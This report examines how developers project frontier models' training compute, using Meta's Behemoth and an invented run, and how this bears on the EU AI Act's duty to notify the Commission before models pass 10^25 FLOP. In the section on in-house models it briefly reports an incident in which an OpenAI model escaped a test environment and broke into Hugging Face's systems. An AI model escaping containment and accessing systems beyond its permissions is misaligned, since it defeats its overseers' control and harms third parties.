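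Expert choice can also leak information about later text into a prediction. A language model must predict each token from the earlier ones alone, but an expert that picks from a whole batch compares tokens with later ones. The model then does better in training than it can when it generates text. Dwarkesh's *Notes on pretraining parallelisms and failed training runs*, based on a conversation with someone familiar with such runs, lists such leaks as one of the two main reasons that pre-training fails. (The other is calculations that are wrong in a consistent direction.) If the team finds the flaw late, it may abandon a branch that used most of the compute so far, and the number of tokens left to train on then rises back toward the original total.

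Meta also chose "chunked" attention for Behemoth. It splits the text into blocks, and in most layers a token can refer only to earlier tokens in its own block. This saves memory and computation on long texts, but Patel and colleagues think it weakened the model's ability to reason over long passages. Switching to full attention mid-run would raise the operations per token without changing N, so the factor of 6 would not account for the increase. In a model as wide as Llama 3.1 405B, full attention over a context of 262,144 tokens more than doubles the compute per token. If 5% of the tokens are in texts that long, the total rises by about 7%.

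Developers sometimes change a model's design after planning begins but before the run starts. Meta originally intended Llama 4 to be dense, according to people quoted by the technology writer Siegler, and some staff resisted the move to a mixture of experts. At Behemoth's total size, a dense design would have raised N from 288 billion to nearly two trillion. Meta would surely have made a dense model smaller, but a projection based on the early plan would still have had little to do with the model it trained.

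Developers try to avoid such surprises with a scaling ladder, a series of small training runs of increasing size that test each choice before the main run. Patel and colleagues say that Meta put some choices into Behemoth without proper tests. Meta's announcement describes MetaP, a technique for finding settings such as learning rates in small models that also work in larger ones. Both accounts can be true, because choosing the learning rate well does not fix a flawed routing method.

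#### Chips and faults

Hardware problems mostly affect a run's schedule, and the time lost to them doesn't add to the architecture-based compute count. They are a normal part of training. *Pretraining LLMs* (Foreman, 2026), a course at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, spends about 30 minutes on starting a run and about 60 on keeping it running, which covers failures, saving checkpoints and restarting automatically.

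The number of chips can also change during a run. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* reports that some developers spread one run over several sites, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI with GPT-4.5. The daily rate is then the sum over all the sites, so it changes whenever a site joins or leaves. A developer that expects more chips in the second week can't use the first week's rate to predict when it will reach a threshold.

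#### Post-training

Post-training compute is the hardest part of the total to predict, because developers often settle the details only after seeing the pre-trained model. For Behemoth, Meta had to "completely overhaul and revamp the recipe". It threw out 95% of its fine-tuning examples, compared with about half for the smaller models. A projection based on the full set would have overstated fine-tuning compute twentyfold, although fine-tuning usually uses too little compute for the error to matter.

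Reinforcement learning could matter much more. Meta describes Behemoth's reinforcement learning as "large-scale" but gives no figure. Epoch AI guesses that the reasoning training of OpenAI's o1 took less than 10% as much compute as pre-training GPT-4o, the model o1 was probably built on. Ten percent of Behemoth's projected pre-training compute would be 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, half the EU's threshold.

Meta's methods also show why the number of rollouts a model learns from is a poor guide to the number it generates. To find hard questions, Meta had the model attempt each one several times before training on it. During training, it dropped questions on which all the answers scored the same, since these teach the model nothing. If the plan is to train on 1 trillion tokens and the filter discards half of what the model writes, the model has to generate 2 trillion:

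2 × (288 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) + 6 × (288 × 10⁹) × (1 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is 25% more than without the filter.

Engineering improvements can also upset the plan. Meta rebuilt its reinforcement learning system so that different models could run on separate chips without waiting for one another, and reports that this made training about ten times as efficient. A developer that had planned a fixed number of rollouts would finish sooner with the same total compute, but one that had booked the chips for a month and used them the whole time could use ten times the compute it projected for this stage.

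### Planned and final figures

Measuring how large these errors usually are would require runs for which the developer published both a plan beforehand and a final figure afterward. A final figure is not enough by itself. For example, Sirovatka and colleagues report that Arcee trained Trinity Large on 17 trillion tokens without a single loss spike, a sudden jump in the loss that can force a team to go back to an earlier checkpoint. A run without spikes gives a developer few reasons to depart from its plan, but the reported total doesn't show whether Arcee had originally aimed for 17 trillion.

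Llama 3.1 405B's total training compute matched Meta's budget, and the model trained on 6% fewer tokens than small-scale experiments had suggested. This suggests that a developer's plan can be reliable when the design is settled, although Meta published the budget and the result together after the run. Behemoth belonged to Meta's first generation of mixture-of-experts models and used a new attention method and a new data source, so its plan was probably much less reliable.

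### How long runs last

A longer run leaves more chances for the plan to change. Epoch AI found that frontier training runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year and would last a full year by around 2029 if the trend continued. It compared the growth of training compute in 42 leading language models released since 2020 with the growth in what their hardware could have done in one year. Only 19 of the models had published or estimated durations.

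If the typical training run lasts one year in March 2029 and run length grows 1.4 times a year, the typical run would last a little over three months in April 2025 and between five and six months in December 2026. Epoch AI's two fitted trends, 4.8 times a year for compute and 3.2 times a year for compute in a fixed-length run, imply that run length grows slightly faster, at 1.5 times a year. The typical run would then last about two and a half months in April 2025 and just under five months in December 2026.

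By either estimate, 48 days would have been short for a model as ambitious as Behemoth. At the reported speed, three months of training would have covered about 57 trillion tokens, near the top of the range that Patel and colleagues had in mind. This is weak evidence that the 30 trillion figure is too low, because a trend across 19 models can't determine how long any one run lasts, and a company with 32,000 chips may finish sooner.

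The trend may also be slowing. Chips and algorithms keep improving, so a developer that starts later can overtake one that started earlier. Under Epoch AI's most aggressive assumptions about this progress, no run should last more than six months. Competition also favors shorter runs, because a company that trains for a year has nothing new to sell in the meantime.

### Watermelon

In 2026, Meta was training another large model, codenamed Watermelon, but much less information about it became public. Techmeme's *Alexandr Wang said Meta's model currently in training, codenamed Watermelon, matches GPT-5.5* summarizes a July Business Insider report on what Wang, the head of Meta's new unit, told employees in an internal meeting. He said the model used an "order of magnitude more compute than Avocado", an earlier Meta model. Meta did not publish the statement.

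Eastmoney's *Meta将不再用水果来命名AI模型* (2026) later identified Watermelon as the codename of Meta's newest model, Wonder Full. In its third-quarter results, Meta (2026) announced the launch of Muse Wonder, which Mark Zuckerberg called "our first frontier model".

Wang's comparison includes no absolute number, so it is useful only to someone who knows Avocado's total. Even that person could estimate Watermelon's total only roughly, because people use "order of magnitude" for anything from about five times to twenty. If Avocado had taken 10²⁵ FLOP, Watermelon's total could be anywhere from 5 × 10²⁵, about equal to the projection for Behemoth, to 2 × 10²⁶, twice California's threshold.

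## The European duty to notify before the threshold is crossed

Meta could choose how much to publish about Behemoth and Watermelon. But a developer that plans to release a model in the EU has to give the European Commission its estimate of the model's total training compute once it knows the total will pass 10²⁵ FLOP. Often it will know this while the model is still training, or before training starts.

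### What Article 52 requires

Article 52(1) of the AI Act, in the current text on the European Commission's page *Article 52*, requires notice "without delay and in any event within two weeks". The two weeks run from the day the model meets the requirement or the day "it becomes known that it will be met". Because notice must come without delay, a developer with a finished estimate can't wait until day 14.

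Strictly, the duty to notify applies to models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has them, so the Commission treats passing that figure as the trigger. The only other trigger it recognizes is another company making a large modification to a systemic-risk model.

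Legislators expected developers to know early whether a model would cross the threshold, because training at this scale takes a lot of planning and developers allocate the compute in advance. According to *Recital 112*, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, early notice helps the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, anticipate which models will reach the market and start working with their developers. Early notice is especially useful for open models, since safeguards are harder to add once anyone can download the weights.

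### The Commission's procedure

In its guidelines, the European Commission turns this into a sequence of steps:

1. Before starting the large pre-training run, the developer estimates the cumulative compute it will use, including any planned post-training.
2. If the estimate is above 10²⁵ FLOP, the developer notifies the Commission within two weeks.
3. If the estimate is lower, the developer keeps track of its actual and expected compute during training and for the rest of the model's life. It notifies the Commission if the total passes the threshold or a new projection shows that it will.
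4. The notice gives the estimate in FLOP to two significant figures and describes the method, including any approximations.

In the third step, a developer needs the projection formula from the Behemoth example, which adds the compute used so far to the compute still planned. The Commission allows a 30% margin partly because developers have to make these estimates before training is complete.

Two significant figures are not always enough to show whether a run has crossed the threshold. The invented run described earlier has a total of 1.024 × 10²⁵ FLOP under the Commission's rules, which rounds to 1.0 × 10²⁵. A run of 9.96 × 10²⁴ FLOP rounds to the same number but is below the threshold. For totals this close to the threshold, the Commission would have to look at the calculation behind the figure.

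The other duties for systemic-risk models, such as evaluating the model and reducing its risks, begin when the model meets the requirement, not when the developer sends the notice. If a developer fails to notify, the Commission can designate the model as having systemic risk and fine the company.

### Six points at which a developer learns more

Neither the Act nor the guidelines name the day on which a developer "knows" its model will pass the threshold. Erben and colleagues reason that a company about to spend so much on computing must have planned for it. Developers have published little about how they plan, so the timings in the study are approximate. It lists six points at which the developer's estimate improves:

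| Point | Usual time | What the developer knows | Drawback of notice at this point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Infrastructure planning | 3 to 12 months before training | Most compute it could use, rough size of the model | Very uncertain |
| 2. Architectural design | 1 to 3 months before | Design, approximate parameters and data | Still quite uncertain |
| 3. Scaling experiments | 2 to 6 weeks before | Tested design and training settings | Method may still change |
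| 4. Commitment of resources | Days to 2 weeks before | Final configuration, chips set aside | Regulator has little time to prepare |
| 5. Start of training | Day 0 | First measurements of actual use | Developer has already committed the money |
| 6. End of training | Typically 2 to 6 months after the start | Final total | Too late to prevent anything |

Erben and colleagues recommend that the developer give notice at the fourth point. By then it has finished its experiments and committed the chips, so its estimate is reliable, but it has not yet used most of the compute. The Commission's procedure leads to notice at about the same time, because a developer that must estimate its total compute before the run will have its best figures just before the run starts.

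The study gives inconsistent times for this moment. Its table shows developers committing resources a few days to two weeks before training. Its summary says that developers would typically be sure one to three weeks before, but also that they finalize compute allocation three to four weeks before.

Under the two-week deadline, a developer that commits its chips three weeks before training has to notify at least a week before training starts, while one that commits them two days before could notify as late as the twelfth day of training. At the speed Meta reported, Behemoth would have passed 10²⁵ FLOP on its tenth day of training, so the notice could have arrived after the model crossed the threshold even if the two weeks had begun before training did.

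A notice this early also provides little information about risk, because there is no model to test. Erben and colleagues therefore propose that developers send a more detailed report when training ends and another when the model is final. Article 52 requires only the first notice. The main argument for it is that it gives regulators time to prepare. If a regulator needs four weeks to set up an evaluation, for example, the developer needs to notify it at least four weeks before the model is finished.

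The study also proposes that the developer send more evidence than the Commission asks for. Its list includes the number and type of chips in each phase, the expected utilization, the number format, and the shortest and longest planned durations. The durations would be particularly helpful for a run near the threshold, since they would show whether the shortest planned run stays below it.

### The invented run, day by day

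In the invented run, pre-training takes 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the developer has already used 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to generate the synthetic data. If the developer has not decided whether to use reinforcement learning when pre-training starts, its estimate is 8.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This is below the threshold, so it does not have to notify the Commission, but it does have to keep track of its compute.

It trains on 8,000 GPUs, each achieving 400 trillion operations a second. (This speed leaves out recomputation.) The cluster's daily output is

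8,000 × (400 × 10¹²) × 86,400 seconds ≈ 2.76 × 10²³ FLOP

so pre-training takes 26 days. On day 20, managers approve reinforcement learning that will take 1.44 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The projection rises to 1.024 × 10²⁵, and the developer has until day 34 to notify the Commission.

Reinforcement learning begins when pre-training ends. Generating answers is slow, so suppose the chips average a quarter of their earlier speed, or 6.9 × 10²² FLOP a day. Reaching the threshold takes another 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or a little over 17 days.

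| Day | Event | Compute used (10²⁴ FLOP) | Projected total (10²⁴ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Pre-training starts | 1.60 | 8.80 |
| 20 | Managers approve reinforcement learning | 7.13 | 10.24 |
| 26 | Pre-training ends, reinforcement learning starts | 8.80 | 10.24 |
| 34 | Last day for notice | 9.35 | 10.24 |
| 43 | Model passes 10²⁵ FLOP | 10.00 | 10.24 |
| 47 | Reinforcement learning ends | 10.24 | 10.24 |

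The Commission receives notice at least nine days before the model crosses the threshold and 13 days before training ends. That is less than half of the four weeks in the study's example. If the duty applied only after the model crossed the threshold, the developer could wait until day 57, ten days after training ends.

The deadline for notice depends on the date of approval, but the date of crossing also depends on how fast the chips run. During reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, DeepSeek's chips ran at roughly a tenth to a fifth of their pre-training speed. At a tenth of that speed, the invented model would not cross the threshold until day 69. If the developer instead spent the extra compute on more pre-training at full speed, the model would cross on day 30, four days before notice was due. A late change to the plan can therefore put a model over the threshold before the developer has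 to notify the Commission.

The result also assumes that the developer had not decided earlier to use reinforcement learning. If it had planned to from the start, the first estimate would have been 1.024 × 10²⁵, and notice would have been due within two weeks of that estimate. Reinforcement learning is now a normal part of making a language model, so a developer that left it out of the first estimate would need a good explanation. If everyone expects the developer to use it, waiting to approve it formally should not delay the notice.

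### Training without a clear end

The fourth point in the study's table assumes that the developer commits its resources once. Erben and colleagues recognize that this may become less common. A developer might update a model continuously or add a large amount of post-training to an existing one. Such additions can also be quick, because the developer reuses the old design and may need fewer experiments.

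For continuous training, they suggest requiring notice when the developer commits to a training program it expects to pass the threshold within a set period. They don't say how long that period should be, but the choice has a large effect.

Suppose the invented developer skips the reinforcement learning and instead updates its model every week, using 5 × 10²² FLOP each time. Starting from 8.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the model reaches the threshold after 24 weeks. If the period is six months, the developer has to notify within two weeks of committing to the weekly updates. If it is three months, the crossing doesn't fall within the period until week 11, and the developer has to notify by week 13.

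The Commission has not set how far ahead companies must look, and how far they can look depends on their planning. A company that approves its computing budget monthly could say that it knows only four weeks ahead, even though anyone could project its compute further from the weekly trend. A fixed period would treat companies with short and long budgets alike and give the Commission a more predictable amount of warning.

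Further training by a second company raises a similar problem. Erben and colleagues would require notice once it is reasonably certain that the original and added compute together will pass the threshold. That would close the gap that the Commission's one-third test leaves just above the threshold.

### How likely is "reasonably likely"?

Under the Act, the developer's duty to notify begins when it becomes known that the model will meet the requirement. In its guidelines interpreting the Act, the European Commission says notice may be due before training is complete if the developer can foresee that the model is "reasonably likely" to meet it. An event can be reasonably likely without anyone knowing that it will happen, so the guidelines appear to require less certainty than the Act does.

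In the invented run, suppose the reinforcement learning team submits its proposal on day 10, when managers think it has a 60% chance of approval, and it is approved on day 20. Under the Act's wording, the two weeks begin on day 20, because nobody knows before then that the model will pass the threshold. Under the Commission's wording, they could begin on day 10, which would make notice due on day 24.

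The Commission gives no percentage. "More likely than not" would be a workable reading and would cover the 60% case. Erben and colleagues use stricter phrases, such as "reasonably certain", and call for more clarity about how much certainty the duty requires. If a dispute reached the Court of Justice, a developer could argue that the guidelines cannot replace a standard of knowledge with one of likelihood.

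A developer in doubt has good reason to notify, because the notice consists of a number and an explanation of how the developer reached it, while failing to send one can lead to a fine. The main drawback is that the guidelines don't explain how to withdraw a notice if the projected total falls. For example, the invented developer could cancel some of its reinforcement learning on day 30, or publish enough of its synthetic data to bring the total back under 10²⁵. It would then presumably tell the Commission that the projection had changed.

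### An estimate of 9 × 10²⁴

A developer's best estimate of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP is below the threshold of 10²⁵, but with a 30% margin of error the true total could be anywhere from 6.3 × 10²⁴ to 1.17 × 10²⁵. The chance that it exceeds the threshold is 31% if every value in that range is equally likely, and 23% if the errors follow a bell curve with 95% of them inside the range.

On the most straightforward reading of the guidelines, this developer does not have to notify. The Commission tells developers to compare the estimate, not the top of its margin, with the threshold, and to monitor the run if the estimate is below it. A chance of 23% to 31% also falls short of "more likely than not". Comparing the top of the margin with the threshold would require notice for every estimate above 7.7 × 10²⁴, in effect lowering the threshold by almost a quarter.

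By the same logic, a developer with an estimate of 1.1 × 10²⁵ has to notify because the estimate is above the threshold, even though the true total could be as low as 7.7 × 10²⁴.

Monitoring should resolve most of these cases before the run ends. Once the developer has spent 8 × 10²⁴ of the 9 × 10²⁴, it can calculate that part from its logs, perhaps to within 2%. If the remaining 10²⁴ is still uncertain by 30%, the total is between about 8.5 × 10²⁴ and 9.5 × 10²⁴. The developer can then be confident of staying below the threshold unless it changes the plan.

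If the estimate rises instead, the date of the new calculation matters because that is when the developer learns it will cross the threshold. The guidelines ask developers to monitor compute "closely" but don't say how often. A developer that recalculates monthly could discover the crossing weeks later than one that recalculates daily, although it could reasonably have foreseen the crossing sooner. Updating the projection after every change to the plan would avoid this and take almost no effort.

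### Arguing that the model is not a systemic risk

A developer can use its notice to argue that the model should not count as a systemic risk despite its compute, but the burden of proof is on the developer. Since the model may not exist yet, the Commission accepts forecasts of benchmark scores, for example ones based on smaller training runs, and strongly advises including details such as the number of parameters and the training data. Erben and colleagues suggest comparing the model with existing models of similar design.

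The invented model would be a better candidate than most because it exceeds the threshold by 2%, and the Commission says it will consider how far the total is above the threshold. The standard for "high-impact capabilities" also rises with the most advanced models, while the threshold stays at 10²⁵. As those models improve, more providers of models just above the threshold should be able to show that theirs are well behind the most advanced ones.

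Promising to make the model safe doesn't help a developer contest the classification, because the Commission reasons that a model with safeguards still poses the underlying risks and that the developer still has to manage them. The developer's duties continue while the Commission considers the developer's arguments against classification. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the extra duties end on the day the developer learns of the decision. The developer has to notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, which could easily happen if it kept training the model.

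### Models kept in-house

The Act is less clear on whether a developer must notify the Commission about a model it never intends to release. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". The duties also fall on the "provider", meaning the company that places a model on the market.

Zhang Ying argues from these definitions in Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026) that the Act has a gap for unreleased models. The article responds to an incident in summer 2026 in which an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI was testing the model internally and did not intend to release it, so Zhang considers it debatable whether the duties for systemic-risk models applied to it.

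That argument cannot exclude every unreleased model from the duty to notify, because the European Commission expects notice before training ends, when a model is normally not yet on the market. The Commission seems to resolve this by looking at the developer's intention. When the duties took effect on 2 August 2025, it expected notice within two weeks from companies that had trained, were training or were planning to train a systemic-risk model "with a view to placing" it on the market. Its *General FAQ* likewise refers to models "to be placed on the EU market".

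Whether Meta had to notify the Commission about Behemoth could have depended on its plans for the model. Meta had reportedly finished training Behemoth by July 2025 but had not released it. If, on 2 August, Meta still planned to release it in the EU, the Commission would have expected a notice by 16 August. If Meta had already decided to shelve the model, it could have argued that no notice was due. Outsiders cannot tell which was the case.

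The guidelines also count a model as placed on the market if it is used for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) discusses the related case of a developer that builds a model into its own AI system and makes that system available or puts it into service. The exception for purely internal processes does not apply to models with systemic risk.

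These rules could apply to the teacher in the invented run, which took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, if the company never released it. The Commission could say that generating training data for a model the company plans to sell was essential for providing the product. The company could reply that generating training data is research and development, which the definition excludes. If the company used the teacher only in the United States, it could also argue that it never placed the teacher on the EU market.

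The Commission's position is stronger when a company relies on an unreleased model in its daily business than when it only tests one. A model can also cause harm during testing, as the Hugging Face incident showed, but in that case the definition favours Zhang's position. California's law avoids the problem because it covers a developer that starts training intending to pass the threshold, whether or not it plans a release. The Commission cannot change the definition in the Act, but it could reduce the uncertainty by stating in its guidelines that a developer must notify unless it has firmly ruled out both release and business use.

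### Enforcement since August 2026

The duty to notify has applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has only been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models, require safety measures or a recall, and impose fines. Models on the market before August 2025, such as Llama 3.1 405B, have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their additional duties, so the Office must already have had some idea of which companies they were. Mätzler writes that the Office now expects developers to have checked whether their models meet the systemic-risk criteria. It has also opened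 a channel for whistleblowers, who may be the most likely source of information about a training run that a company has not declared.

Huxiu reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and more than 30 other companies were among the recipients, and that the Commission has not published the full list. No published account describes a fine for failing to notify.

Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the staff of the Commission's evaluation unit at 36, or about one person for each of the 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP that Epoch AI had identified by mid-2025. A unit of this size could not examine every model closely, but early notice would help it decide which to examine first.

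### Whether the threshold will change

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted on 8 July, amended several parts of the AI Act with effect from 27 July. The Commission's page with the updated text marks no amendment to Article 52. A law firm's summary, Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), mentions delayed deadlines and a ban on apps that create fake nude images, among other changes, but no change to the systemic-risk threshold.

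Article 51(3) lets the Commission change the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. Recital 111 describes the threshold as "initial" and says it should change over time to reflect better algorithms and more efficient hardware.

*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update to the threshold but the Commission had not committed to one. Bertuzzi expected dozens of models to pass the threshold in the following months. No change had become public by early December.

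There are good arguments for both raising and lowering the threshold. A higher threshold would keep the group of covered models small, while better algorithms are a reason for a lower one. Raising it to 10²⁶, as Erben and colleagues recommend, would exempt the invented model and, if McCandlish's account is right, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026. The Commission would then have to designate the strongest of them one by one.

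A change to the threshold would also affect runs already under way. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10²⁶ on day 30 of the invented run, the developer would no longer expect to cross it. If the Commission instead lowered it to 8 × 10²⁴, the model would already have crossed it. Erben and colleagues want regulators to publish their expected direction in advance so that companies can plan runs lasting several months.

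### The public list

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. The article sets no deadline for the first list, and the Commission does not appear to have published one as of early December 2026.

Even a complete list would not show every notice the Commission had received. A developer might declare a model on day 34 of training that does not qualify until day 43, or that never qualifies because the developer changes its plans. The Commission also has to protect trade secrets, which could include the existence of an unannounced model. The article does not require the list to give compute figures, so the public could learn that a model had passed 10²⁵ FLOP but not by how much.
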